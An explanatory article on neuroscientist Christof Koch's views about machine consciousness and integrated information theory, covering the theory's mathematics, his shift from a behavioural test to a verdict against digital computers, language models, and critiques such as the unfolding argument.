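# Christof Koch on AI Risk and Machine Consciousness

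## Who Koch is and the theory behind his claims

Christof Koch is a German-American neuroscientist who has studied consciousness since the late 1980s and helped develop integrated information theory (IIT), one of the best-known scientific theories of consciousness. He also speaks and writes for the public about artificial intelligence. People often confuse the question of whether a machine can feel with the question of whether it can be dangerous. Koch holds that conventional digital computers, which run stored programs on clocked transistor circuits, cannot feel, however clever they become, but that machines can be dangerous. Koch (2019) discusses both concerns in a magazine article, *Proust among the Machines*. He wrote on the first page that true artificial intelligence would "profoundly affect humankind's future, including whether it has one", and then spent most of the article on whether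 such a machine would experience anything.

The two answers fit together because Koch treats intelligence and consciousness as different things. Intelligence is the ability to learn, plan and cope with new situations. Consciousness is having experience of any kind, which Koch describes, following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, as there being something it is like to be the system. A toothache, for example, is a conscious experience that requires no intelligence. A machine that felt nothing could still do great harm, so Koch's warnings about AI could be right even if IIT is false. His conclusion about whether machines can feel, however, depends heavily on the theory.

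### Career

Koch, the son of German diplomats, grew up in several countries and finished school in Rabat, Morocco. He studied physics at the University of Tübingen, took his doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in 1982, and spent four years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly in its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. From 1986 to 2013 he was on the faculty of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). During those years he and Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, began the modern search for the neuronal correlates of consciousness, the smallest set of brain mechanisms sufficient for a particular experience. He joined the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle as chief scientific officer in 2011 and became its president in 2015. ARC-Cogitate, a research consortium that tests theories of consciousness, says in its short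 biography *Christof Koch* that he stepped down as president at the start of the pandemic and became chief scientist of the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation, which funds consciousness research. In 2026 the Allen Institute's website still listed him as a Meritorious Investigator.

### From experience to physics

Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is the main developer of IIT. He published the first version in 2004, and he and his colleagues have rewritten the mathematics several times since. Tononi and Koch begin by listing what is true of every experience, then work out what a physical system would need to match the list. Most researchers in the field start from the brain instead, looking for the activity that goes with experience.

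Koch gave a spoken version of the list in early 2025, in the *Into the Impossible* podcast episode *What Human Quality Keeps Us Ahead Of AI*. He said that an experience is one, is specific, has boundaries and has structure. The theory's reference paper, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), adds that an experience exists for whoever has it. It uses the example of someone who wakes up in a bedroom and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The experience is specific because it is this scene and no other. It is one because its left and right halves are not experienced separately. It has boundaries because it excludes the wall behind the person's head, and it has structure because, within it, the body lies on the bed and the bed stands in the room.

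Albantakis and colleagues call these properties axioms because they think no conceivable experience could lack them. They argue that experience must be unified because anyone who tries to imagine an experience that is not a single whole ends up imagining two experiences, each a whole of its own. They leave out the sense of self, emotion and the flow of time, since people can conceive of experiences without them and sometimes reach such states through meditation or drugs. Intelligence and language are not on the list either. The axiom about boundaries is the least secure. In *Integrated information theory*, a broadly sympathetic review from outside Tononi's group, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) accept it as a reasonable assumption but do not find it obvious from introspection.

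The theory then translates the properties of experience into physical terms. It holds that to exist physically is to have causal power, the ability to change other things and be changed by them. A conscious system must have this power over itself. Koch calls this intrinsic causal power, the degree to which a system's present state constrains its own past and future states. Because experience is unified, the system must have this power as a whole, beyond what its parts would have separately.

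That surplus is what the mathematics measures. The theorist describes the system as a set of units and works out, for every state the units could be in, how probable each next state is. This gives the next state that the present one picks out most strongly. Then the theorist cuts the system into parts, replacing connections between them with random noise, and checks how much less probable the same next state becomes. The loss from a cut is

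φ = p × log₂(p / p_cut)

where p is the probability with the wiring intact and p_cut the probability after the cut. The same calculation runs backwards in time, to the past state that best accounts for the present one, and the lower of the two results counts. Among all possible cuts, the one that does the least damage for the number of connections it could sever sets the system's score. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, call this cut the weakest link. In a simulated network of four units with no weak spot, they found that φ came to 48 per cent of the causal information the network had about itself. In a second network, where one of the four units had only weak ties to the rest, it came to 10 per cent.

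### A schematic example with two units

A schematic example, far too small to model anything real, shows the arithmetic. Two units, A and B, are each either on or off, and at every tick each copies the other's last state. If A is now on and B is off, then at the next tick A will certainly be off and B on. Cutting the connection from B to A, which means replacing it with a coin toss, lowers the probability of that outcome from 1 to 1/2, a loss of one bit. Cutting only the connection from A to B also loses one bit. Cutting both lowers the probability to 1/4, a loss of two bits. Every cut reduces predictability, so the pair counts as one whole. The loss per connection is the same for all three cuts, and the tie-breaking rule in IIT 4.0 selects the largest total loss, which makes φ equal to 2. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (Griffith, 2026) lists the same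 value for this pair under the 2008, 2014 and 2023 versions of the theory.

If A instead holds its own state while B goes on copying A, influence runs only from A to B. Any line from B back to A carries nothing, so adding noise to it leaves the probability at 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Because the weakest link sets the score, φ is zero, even though B depends completely on A. Albantakis and colleagues' definition extends this to networks of any size. If even one unit cannot influence another, directly or through intermediaries, the whole network scores zero, whatever it computes.

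Griffith, a former doctoral student of Koch's, thinks the copying pair does not deserve its score of 2, because each unit has only one input and the information is never combined anywhere. Griffith also thinks that two identical brain hemispheres that only swapped states would not share a single experience. Tononi's own group has also revised its formula. In *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) argue that a perfectly predictable system has no alternatives open to it and so cannot make a difference to itself. Under the revised formula, every fully deterministic system scores zero, so the copying pair must be a little unreliable to score anything. If each unit copies correctly nine times in ten, the pair's φ is about 0.3.

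The scores of other small networks have changed more between versions of IIT. In Griffith's table, which covers the cause side of the calculation, a network of one AND gate and one OR gate scores 0.88 under the 2008 version, 1.62 under the 2014 version and zero under the 2023 version. Scores for one-way wiring have been more stable, with every one-way pair in the table scoring zero from the 2014 version on. Arguments from IIT that depend on the pattern of connections are therefore more reliable than those that depend on a particular value.

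### From small φ to capital Φ

Small φ determines whether a set of units is one system, but it does not yet give an amount of consciousness. The same units can belong to many overlapping sets with a positive φ, and because experience has definite borders, only the set with the highest φ qualifies. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, one pair has a φ of 0.17, all three units together have 0.13, and one unit alone has 0.06, so the pair qualifies and the third unit is excluded.

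Koch uses this rule to explain why two people in conversation do not fuse into one mind. The causal interaction within each brain is far greater than the interaction between them. He said on Into the Impossible that if enough artificial wires connected the two brains, at some point both people would be replaced by a single consciousness with two mouths and four legs. He thinks the reverse happens when surgeons cut the fibres between a patient's hemispheres, leaving two minds in one skull.

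For the winning set, the theorist works out what each subset of units specifies about the past and future of the others, and how these constraints overlap. Tononi and Koch hold that the resulting structure is the experience. The φ values of all its components add up to capital Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information. Φ can be zero or positive, and Tononi and Koch take it as the amount of consciousness, so a system with a Φ of zero feels nothing.

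The theory implies that very simple systems can have a trace of experience, and Koch accepts this. He thinks being a paramecium, a single-celled organism with no nervous system, may feel a little like something until its membrane dissolves.

### Why nobody can calculate Φ for a brain or a chip

There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide n units into two groups. That is one way for two units, 524,287 for twenty, and a number with about ninety digits for 300. *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) gives a practical limit of around 15 to 20 units for checking them all. The number of divisions into more than two groups grows even faster, and Griffith (2014), in *A Principled Infotheoretic φ-like Measure*, put the limit for an exhaustive search at 32 units, even on a supercomputer.

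Each division also requires probabilities for every state the system could be in. The physicist Max Tegmark pointed out in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) that 300 on/off units have more possible states than the universe has particles. A human brain has on the order of a hundred billion neurons, and a modern processor has billions of transistors. To find where φ peaks, IIT also requires a search through every subset of units and every scale of description, from molecules to brain regions and from microseconds to minutes.

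Nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system. Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ has no defined value for a brain, so a faster computer would not be enough to calculate it. The formulas assume that the next state depends only on the present state, whereas brain activity, at the scales neuroscientists usually model, also depends on earlier states.

Clinicians use a proxy for Φ called the perturbational complexity index. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record how varied the electrical response is. In conscious people the response spreads and differs from place to place, while in deep sleep and under anaesthesia it stays local and uniform. The index already helps doctors assess patients with brain injuries, and Koch has started a company, Intrinsic Powers, to bring this kind of test into intensive care units. But the index has no known mathematical link to the Φ of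 a brain, and Barrett and colleagues point out that the results arguably fit rival theories just as well. No one has measured the Φ of a computer chip, so claims about it, including Koch's, are inferred from the chip's wiring and from small circuits for which Φ has been worked out.

### Functionalism and the global workspace

The main alternative to IIT is functionalism, the view that anything that carries out the right functions or computations is conscious, whatever it is made of. For a functionalist, neurons matter because of the job they do, and a system of transistors that did the same job would also be conscious. On the podcast, Koch said that most philosophers and most theories in psychology and neuroscience are functionalist, and that IIT is the minority view.

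Global neuronal workspace theory is the most prominent scientific theory of this type. It derives from the "blackboard" of 1970s computer science, a shared store that many specialised programs could read and write. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed that a network of long-range neurons, with important parts towards the front of the brain, plays the same role. As Koch explains the theory, most brain activity, such as the signals that steer the eyes, stays local and unconscious. When activity in some region passes a threshold, it sets off a wave of excitation across the whole network. Language, planning, memory and reward circuits can then use the information, and this broadcast makes it conscious. The workspace holds only one item at a time, so new contents replace old ones.

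The theory explains better than IIT why people can usually report, remember and act on what they are conscious of, because on this theory consciousness consists in availability for those uses. It also implies that a computer with the workspace built into it will be conscious.

Functionalists can consider a system's internal organisation as well as its behaviour. On the workspace theory, consciousness depends on a particular internal organisation, which a program might lack even if it produced the right answers. Functionalists who accept this theory disagree with Koch about programs that do reproduce the organisation. They consider that enough for consciousness, but under IIT it doesn't determine whether the system is conscious, because Φ is a property of the physical circuit. One circuit can have high Φ and another none, even if both give the same output for every input.

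This raises a problem of evidence for Koch's side. In December 2026, Fleming raised a similar problem in *The Elusive Self*, a blog on the science of the mind, in response to Tononi, Anil Seth and Ned Block, who had separated intelligence from consciousness much as Koch does. Fleming objected that they count the performance of any function as intelligence, so every capacity that a cognitive scientist could measure in an AI counts as intelligence rather than consciousness. If so, no test of what a machine can do would show that it is conscious.

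## From a test for conscious machines to a verdict against digital computers, 2008 to 2019

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran a special report on the singularity, the point at which some technologists expect machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence. It included Koch and Tononi's *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2008), whose subtitle began with "Yes". Koch and Tononi thought that consciousness depended only on mathematics, logic and the laws of nature, so they saw no reason in principle why engineers could not reproduce it, and they expected that someone eventually would. In 2019 Koch published a book and a magazine article arguing that conventional digital computers would never feel anything.

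The two positions have more in common than this suggests. But in the years between them, Koch gave up the idea that a machine could show it was conscious through its behavior.

### What a conscious machine could do without

Much of the 2008 article argues that consciousness does not require various human abilities, and it uses neurological cases to support most of these claims. Dreamers are nearly cut off from their surroundings and can barely move, yet they have vivid experiences. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French editor, was fully conscious when he dictated a memoir by blinking his left eye after a stroke had paralysed him. H.M., a patient who lost most of his hippocampus to surgery in 1953, could form no new long-term memories but was plainly conscious. People with damage to the front of the brain may show no emotion and still see and hear much as others do. Koch and Tononi also ruled out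 language as a requirement, since infants, monkeys and mice have none. They ruled out attention and self-reflection too, noting that a runner on a mountain trail can be intensely aware of the trail without introspection.

Koch and Tononi then assumed that if an evolved animal can be conscious without something, a machine can too. A conscious machine would therefore need no body, language, memory or feelings, and could be "a cold, calculating engine". Their argument about the body was the least complete, because the dreamers and patients they cited had all interacted with the world earlier in their lives. They left open whether consciousness needs such interaction in early childhood to develop.

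Koch and Tononi used two devices to explain what consciousness does require. The first, a simple light sensor called a photodiode, beeps whenever a screen lights up, while a person sitting next to it says "light" or "dark". Both can tell the two conditions apart, but only the person sees anything. Koch and Tononi attributed the difference to information. The photodiode has two possible states, so it registers one bit when the screen goes dark. A person who sees darkness rules out not only light but also every colour, face and film frame that could have been there instead.

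The second device, a one-megapixel camera whose sensors are each either on or off, can record 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different patterns, enough for every frame of every film that anyone could ever make. Koch and Tononi denied that it was conscious, because its million sensors work independently and would do the same if someone cut the chip into pieces. They held that a conscious system must have a huge repertoire of states and also be a single whole. Φ was meant to capture both, and in 2008 they already treated it as the measure of how conscious a system is. They placed a person above both a tree frog and a supercomputer on this scale.

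### The picture test

Nobody can calculate Φ for a real machine, so Koch and Tononi proposed an outward sign of consciousness. They did not want to rely on conversation, as in the Turing test, where a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The chatbot ALICE and the chess computer Deep Blue had already matched people at narrow tasks without giving any evidence of consciousness.

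In their picture test, a judge shows the machine an image and asks for a concise description. The article's example is a frame from the film *Repo Man*, in which one man points a gun at another in front of shelves of bottles. The machine should recognise a robbery in a liquor store, identify what is missing from the picture, such as a getaway car, and explain that the second man has raised his hands because of the gun. It would count as being as conscious as a person only if, for any scene, the judge could not tell its answers from a person's.

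Koch and Tononi expected programs to label thousands of common objects "very soon", but did not think this would be enough. A programmer could add a rule that a man, a gun and a terrified customer mean a robbery, but the program might then raise the alarm over a five-year-old with a toy pistol. They wrote that a "sufficiently conscious machine would not make such a mistake."

Three years later, Koch and Tononi (2011) turned the test into a puzzle. *A Test for Consciousness*, in Scientific American, gave readers a version to try at home with the magazine and a pair of scissors. They wrote that their strategy relied on there being something only a conscious machine can do. Koch's column that September, *Testing for Consciousness in Machines*, described two procedures, both based on asking what is wrong with a picture, a question any six-year-old can answer.

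In one test, the tester takes random photographs from the web, blacks out the middle third of each, and shuffles the left and right sides. Only one of the composites has two sides from the same photograph, and the computer must find it. The black strip prevents it from matching lines or textures across the join. In the other test, the tester inserts an object into several images so that it makes sense in all but one. For example, a potted plant would look wrong in front of a computer screen, where a keyboard belongs. Koch conceded that a collection of specialised modules might beat one such test, but thought that a large variety of them would defeat any machine of the day. In his view, a machine that held all its knowledge of the world in one highly integrated system would find the answers easily and "would consciously perceive a scene".

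This reasoning supports the claim that a highly integrated machine would pass the test, but not the claim that a machine without much integration would fail, which the test also requires. Koch and Tononi's evidence for the second claim was that the software of 2008 and 2011 failed, and later software could overturn that evidence by passing.

Research on people was also casting doubt on the converse. The September column ended with a promise to describe a nearly identical test that psychologists had devised to measure how much of this work the unconscious mind can do. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, cite a 2013 paper by Mudrik and Koch on people's responses to ordinary and odd scenes that they could not consciously see. Its title calls the finding "a case for unconscious integration". Tononi and Koch suggested that some feats of this kind might belong to a second, smaller consciousness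 in the same brain, and that others might come from circuits with no feedback and no experience. Either way, a correct answer does not show that the system giving it is conscious in the way a person is.

### How to build one, as of 2008

In 2008, Koch and Tononi saw two ways to make a conscious machine, copying the brain or evolving something new. They were pessimistic about copying, for practical reasons. Biologists had mapped the roughly 6,000 chemical synapses of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but more than twenty years later nobody had a working model of its 302 nerve cells. A human brain has a couple of hundred trillion synapses, and their strengths keep changing. Koch and Tononi wrote that a simulation with millions of poorly known parameters would not produce consciousness in the foreseeable future, but they did not say that a perfect simulation would feel nothing.

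Koch and Tononi found it more plausible to start from a simplified mammal-like design and let it evolve. Sony's robot dog Aibo and its humanoid Qrio were rudimentary attempts, too dependent on fixed rules to pass the picture test. Koch and Tononi had more hope for the vision systems of Tomaso Poggio, a computational neuroscientist at MIT, which learned to sort real photographs using layers of neuron-like elements. These rivalled the best machine vision of the time, but their performance dropped when the test moved from cloudy New England to sunny Southern California. Koch and Tononi thought such systems would have to become much more robust and handle essentially every scene. They did not require the systems to run on any particular kind of chip.

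### Why behaviour stopped counting

By 2015 Tononi and Koch had an argument against any test of this kind. A feed-forward network has a Φ of zero because its signals pass from one layer to the next and never return. But for computations of limited length, engineers can replace any network that has feedback with a feed-forward one that gives approximately the same outputs for the same inputs, though it usually needs many more units. A feed-forward system that reproduced a human brain's responses in this way could pass the Turing test, but according to IIT it would have no experience.

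Tononi and Koch therefore concluded that "there cannot be an ultimate Turing test for consciousness". They still considered behaviour a good first guide to consciousness in people and animals, whose brains evolved in similar ways, but thought that one has to examine a machine's circuits. Their 2011 puzzle remained a possible example of "practical CAPTCHA-like tests", named after the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. They also listed labelling images among the tasks that feed-forward networks already did well.

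Koch went further in a talk at MIT on 13 April 2018, *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?* Poggio, who had supervised him as a graduate student, believed that a test for intelligence is also a test for consciousness, and had invented the title as a challenge. Koch (2018) argued that the two tests are not equivalent. He opened by showing the audience a photograph taken at Halloween and asking what was going on in it, as a judge would ask a machine in the picture test. He later returned to the photograph as an example of intelligence, saying that the audience had used their "native intelligence" to work out that the couple in it were protesting against Donald Trump's election. Ten years earlier he had proposed the same skill as a sign of consciousness. He also said in the talk that once engineers know what a test consists of, they can always train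 a network to pass it.

People now routinely use multimodal models, which take images as well as text, to explain photographs and film stills. The liquor-store scene is no longer a hard case for software, although the full test is much stricter because it demands human performance on every possible scene. Koch no longer predicts what machines will be unable to do. The online version of *Will Machines Ever Become Conscious?*, his 2019 Scientific American article, was later revised and mentions ChatGPT o1, Gemini and Claude. In it he advises anyone who objects that a model still can't do something to wait a few months for a version that can. His verdict on whether such machines feel anything is the same as in the 2019 print edition.

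### From suspicion to verdict

If behaviour cannot settle the matter, the answer for digital computers depends on how they are physically built. In 2015 Tononi and Koch were still cautious, writing that they "suspect" a computer simulating a brain would "likely" break up into many tiny systems, each with a low Φ, because each transistor connects to only a few others, whereas a cortical neuron has a great many inputs and outputs.

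Koch was blunter in a public lecture for the Santa Fe Institute on 24 January, most likely in 2017. He said that digital brains would never have experiences like ours, no matter how closely their software mimicked a human brain. The institute's notice gives no year, but it describes Koch as president of the Allen Institute, a post he took up in 2015, and names a book older than his 2019 one as his most recent. The Allen Institute's *Consciousness rising*, an item about Koch on the brain and artificial intelligence, is dated 20 January 2017.

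In June 2017 Koch and Tononi published "Can We Quantify Machine Consciousness?" in IEEE Spectrum. According to the Engineering Ethics Blog (2017), they concluded that a standard stored-program computer can give a good impression of conscious behaviour, but its structure rules out actual consciousness. In 2008 they had written in the same magazine that the right performance might prove a machine conscious.

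Some of Koch's reasons in the MIT talk did not depend on IIT. He argued that experience can continue when a person is doing nothing intelligent, and described floating in a dark, silent tank of warm salt water in Singapore until he lost all sense of his body, time and thought. He said he was still conscious, but had no idea that two hours had passed until his daughter knocked on the lid. He also cited clinical evidence that intelligence depends mostly on the front of the cortex and experience on the back. These points help to show that intelligence and consciousness are different, but not that a computer has intelligence without consciousness.

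He based this on the theory and on work in progress with a miniature computer consisting of a clock, a data register and some simple logic. Its Φ was very low and stayed the same whichever program it ran. Koch expected the result to generalise to larger machines, and other IIT researchers later worked out a formal version. He told the audience that if a perfect computer simulation of a brain said it was conscious, they shouldn't believe it, calling it "all fake."

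Koch's book *The Feeling of Life Itself: Why Consciousness Is Widespread but Can't Be Computed* appeared in 2019. GeekWire summarized it as saying that animals are conscious, that scientists can measure consciousness objectively, and that nobody can upload consciousness to a computer.

### The 2019 argument against uploading

Koch's December 2019 article in Scientific American is the fullest short statement of the case. He starts from the claim that Φ is a property of the hardware and is minute in a programmable computer. The chip's Φ is the same whether it is calculating taxes or simulating a brain, so he argues that no program can make it conscious.

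Koch answers functionalists with a pair of equivalent circuits like the pair in the 2015 paper. If IIT is right, one has experiences and the other is a zombie, the philosophers' term for something that behaves like a conscious being but feels nothing. The example shows that IIT and functionalism are incompatible, but it does not refute functionalism, because a functionalist can deny that Φ has anything to do with experience.

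Koch denies that a detailed enough simulation could reproduce the brain's causal power along with its behaviour. He compares it to a simulated rainstorm, which makes nothing wet. At MIT he had given the example of a friend, an astrophysicist, whose laptop simulates the black hole at the centre of the galaxy without sucking her in. The program reproduces the mathematics of gravity, but it does not bend space. Koch argues that a program can likewise reproduce the workings of a brain without having the brain's causal power over itself. The comparison works only if consciousness resembles rain or gravity in this respect, and *Can artificial systems become conscious?* objects that consciousness may depend on internal organisation instead.

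Koch then applies this to mind uploading, imagining that scientists scan a dead person's entire brain, down to the synapses, and run a faithful simulation of it. He accepts that, as far as anyone could tell from outside, the simulation would wake up, speak, and have the dead person's memories, cravings and fears. The workspace theory implies that the person would be alive again, but under IIT the simulation would feel only as much as the software in "a fancy Japanese toilet". Because a minute Φ is not zero, IIT allows that small clusters of transistors in the computer might have some trace of experience, but it would not be the dead person's.

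### What had changed since 2008

Koch used Φ as the criterion of consciousness in both 2008 and 2019, and he never thought that supercomputers had much of it, but he changed how he applied it. In 2008 he and Tononi discussed whether "that software" for labelling images would be conscious, as if a program could be a candidate. By 2019 he considered only the physical machine a candidate. Their earlier doubts about brain simulation concerned missing data, which better microscopes and faster computers might supply, whereas his 2019 objection would hold even if the data were perfect.

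The evolutionary route to conscious machines narrowed for the same reason. Koch still thought that evolution favours integration. In simulations he described at MIT, simple creatures evolved over 60,000 generations to run through mazes, and the better runners had brains with a higher Φ. But those brains were only simulated. For a robot evolved this way to be conscious, its wiring would have to be physically built into it. A vision program on an ordinary processor would not qualify as conscious, however well it performed.

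By 2015 Tononi and Koch were more willing to attribute experience to very simple systems. In the 2008 example, a photodiode did not see anything, but they now accepted that a circuit with only a light sensor and a memory element could have a "modicum of experience", which they compared to the little heat that remains in matter one degree above absolute zero.

### Neuromorphic hardware and machine rights

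Koch has always allowed that a machine built the right way could be conscious. In 2018 and 2019 he said that this meant neuromorphic hardware, circuits whose physical wiring copies the layout of a nervous system. IIT allows such a machine to have human-level consciousness if its wiring gives it the same kind of power over itself that a brain has, because the theory considers only how the parts affect one another, not what they are made of.

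It would be difficult to tell whether a particular machine was conscious, since its behaviour would not prove it either way and nobody could calculate its Φ. Tononi and Koch suggested in 2015 that researchers first test IIT on themselves. Someone could have a neuromorphic microcircuit connected to their brain and report whether their experience changed. IIT predicts a change only if the circuit becomes part of the integrated whole that makes up the person's consciousness.

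A machine's moral status would depend on whether it was conscious. Koch and Tononi wrote in 2017, in a passage quoted by the Engineering Ethics Blog, that a highly conscious neuromorphic machine would have intrinsic rights, in particular "the right to its own life and well-being". The 2019 article has a longer list, including rights not to be deleted, not to have one's memory wiped and not to suffer. Koch gives that list while describing what would follow if the workspace theory were true and ordinary computers could become conscious. He does not think they can, so on his view they would have no such rights, however intelligent they were.

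Koch thought that a system with almost no abilities could still be conscious. At MIT he gave the example of brain organoids, pieces of tissue that biologists grow from human stem cells. An organoid has no sensors or limbs and can do practically nothing, but he thought that a large one with dense enough connections "may well be conscious".

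## Language models and the case for and against Koch's verdict, 2023 to 2026

Some people who used ChatGPT after its release in November 2022 came to believe that it had feelings. Koch had already concluded that conventional computers could not have feelings, and language models did not change his mind. In Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* (2024), an interview about his new book *Then I Am Myself the World*, he said that language models would very soon do everything people can do, but that "they will never be conscious." His reason was again the sparse wiring of the hardware. He said that a language model is vastly more intelligent than a mouse and, unlike the mouse, can say that it is conscious, but that only the mouse feels anything.

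Koch expects chatbots to claim consciousness. In early 2025 he pointed out on *Into the Impossible* that they learn from novels, most of which describe the inner lives of their characters, and can repeat what they have read. He thinks the chatbots that deny being conscious do so because their makers don't want to scare the public. Anthropic's Claude 4 told *Scientific American* that it was "genuinely uncertain" whether it was conscious. If Koch is right that consciousness depends on the chip, none of these answers is evidence of whether a chatbot is conscious.

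On the same podcast, Koch said he could show mathematically that no language model in the cloud will ever be conscious, "assuming that integrated information theory is the correct way of looking at consciousness". He deduces this from IIT, so his conclusion can't be more certain than the theory. It also applies only to the machines that companies build now. He told Nautilus that a machine built in the image of the brain could reach human-level consciousness, "possibly using quantum computers", but he did not explain what quantum hardware would add. On the podcast he said that at least two groups had worked out quantum versions of IIT and that researchers had not settled which was best.

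Koch made a further concession in *What Does It ‘Feel’ Like to Be a Chatbot?*, an essay for a 2025 special edition of Scientific American. He wrote that building bigger models cannot settle the question of machine consciousness, and that scientists first need a solid explanation of human consciousness, which they can then extend to machines. He ended the essay by saying that chatbots, like toasters, feel nothing.

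Koch predicts that most people will not share his view. On the podcast he said that people will fall in love with digital beings and ask for moral and legal rights for them, while living surrounded by "zombies, literally". In the essay he expects chatbots to become "emotionally irresistible", especially in a society where people are already isolated. By March 2026 he was describing this as already under way. He told Big Think, in *The inner life we’re trading away*, that attributing consciousness to chatbots erodes more demanding human relationships and "massively devalues the human experience". In an interview for the Templeton Foundation's *consciousness at the core of the cosmos*, he called bots that offer friendship, romance or therapy a "deep fake". He also said that growing large sheets of cortical tissue would be a better way to make an artificial conscious being.

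In *What if The Brain Doesn't Create Consciousness?*, Öz (August 2026) reported that Koch was drawn to analytic idealism, the view that consciousness is fundamental and the brain filters or shapes it. Idealism alone does not determine which machines could be conscious, so his case against chatbot consciousness still depends on IIT.

### A four-unit system and the computer that simulates it

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, December 2024) is a full paper on the miniature computer that Koch mentioned at MIT in 2018. Koch and Tononi are two of its seven authors. The Tiny Blue Dot Foundation, where Koch is chief scientist, lists the work as one of its projects. The project description, *Estimate Integrated Information for Computer Architectures*, gives the expected result in advance, that conventional architectures "cannot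 support artificial consciousness".

Albantakis and colleagues had already compared three systems, each with three on/off units, that respond identically to every input. One had a Φ of 21.01, another 3.64, and the third split into two smaller systems. Findlay and colleagues went further by making one of the systems a programmable computer.

*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes a 117-unit computer that simulates a target system of four on/off units, called P, Q, R and S. The computer has the basic layout of a stored-program machine. Four units in a data register hold the current state of the simulation, and other registers hold the target's rules as a program. A multiplexer (a switching circuit) combines the state with the rules to find the next state. Buffer units store the result until a clock lets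 the data register change. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the target, but the simulation goes through the same sequence of states as the target for as long as both run.

The four target units form a single system whose Φ is high for its size. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero and breaks up into 24 small systems, none with a Φ above 6. The result holds whichever state the computer is in.

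Findlay and colleagues found that grouping the computer's gates into larger units and counting eight updates as one does not reproduce the target's structure. This finding addresses a possible functionalist objection that single gates are the wrong level of analysis and that P, Q, R and S might reappear at a larger scale. IIT requires each larger unit to be integrated in its own right, and the computer's integrated clusters do not line up with the four simulated units. The computer also has bottlenecks, central components through which much of the influence between its parts has to pass.

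They then changed the program. The new target followed Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells that can carry out any computation if there are enough cells. The new target's causal structure was very different from the old one's, but the computer's stayed much the same. This suggests that the program has little effect on what IIT measures.

Findlay and colleagues extend their result to computers in general by arguing that engineers could enlarge the same design until it could simulate anything, including a brain, and that the bottlenecks would remain. They argue from the design because nobody can calculate Φ for a machine of that size. The argument is strongest for computers that resemble the 117-unit model. The processors that run language models do thousands of operations in parallel, and nobody has done the same analysis for their layout.

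The published claims are also narrower than Koch's. According to the 2024 abstract, IIT implies that a computer could simulate human behaviour without having human experience. Marshall and colleagues limit the negative result to classical machines with modular parts, and write that it "remains to be studied" whether computers can be conscious because of their causal power. They propose to model a neuromorphic computer next, to see whether it forms one large whole or breaks up too. Koch's exception for neuromorphic hardware is therefore a prediction that his colleagues have yet to test.

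### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues used the separation of behaviour from Φ to argue against IIT. Scientists learn what people experience from what they say or do, such as pressing a button when they see a face. If engineers "unfold" a network with feedback into its feed-forward equivalent, the reports stay the same, but IIT attributes experience only to the original. If scientists trust the reports, IIT is wrong about the unfolded network. If they don't, Doerig and colleagues argue, they have no way to test IIT.

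In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) designed two circuits for an electronic tollbooth that moves through eight memory states. The circuits differ in how they encode those states in binary. One encoding needs feedback and gives a positive Φ in every state. The other lets signals flow in one direction only, which guarantees a Φ of zero.

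Defenders of IIT reply that researchers should test the theory on healthy adults, whose reports they have good reason to trust, before applying it to anything else. The theory makes some unusual predictions about people, such as Marshall and colleagues' example that neurons that are silent but able to fire should still contribute to an experience, whereas neurons that an experimenter has disabled should not. Researchers could test this without unfolded brains. This answers the charge that nobody can test IIT, but it leaves Koch's verdict on machines untested, because a machine's behaviour could never confirm that the theory extends to it.

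Erik Hoel, who took his doctorate under Tononi, accepts much of the criticism but still thinks that language models feel nothing. In *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he says that probably no current theory of consciousness is correct. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), he asks what conditions a theory must meet to be falsifiable and non-trivial, and finds that many theories fail, including some based on function. He argues that today's language models are too close to simpler systems that have the same inputs and outputs and could not be conscious under any acceptable theory. His proof does not cover models that keep learning while people use them, whereas Koch's argument covers them as long as they run on an ordinary computer.

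### Simple circuits with an enormous Φ

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticized IIT in 2014 for the systems it counts as conscious. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, he argued that very simple circuits can have any amount of integrated information if they are large enough. One example is a circuit that decodes a Reed-Solomon code, a standard method of correcting errors in stored data. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he restated the objection, saying that IIT implies a big enough decoder would have a consciousness "vastly exceeding our own".

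Tononi replied with a 14-page essay on "the conscious grid", in which he accepted that a large grid of simple elements would be conscious and asked Aaronson to reconsider what it is like to stare at a blank wall. Koch gave a similar explanation on Into the Impossible. Seeing a black, empty blackboard involves trillions of relations of left and right, above and below, near and far, even though the experience seems simple. A grid has a matching set of causal relations. This makes it less strange that a grid might experience space, but it does not show that one does, and many people will take the implication that grids are conscious as a reason to reject the theory.

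In *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, Mayeux (2026) has since reported more extreme numbers for rings of on/off units. Each unit takes the exclusive-or of itself and its next two neighbours, so it will be on at the next step if an odd number of the three are on now. Mayeux proved, with every step checked by computer, that such a ring counts as a single whole under IIT 4.0 if it has at least eight units and the number of units is not a multiple of three. When every unit is on, Φ is above 26 million for a ring of twenty and above 10⁴⁶ for a ring of forty.

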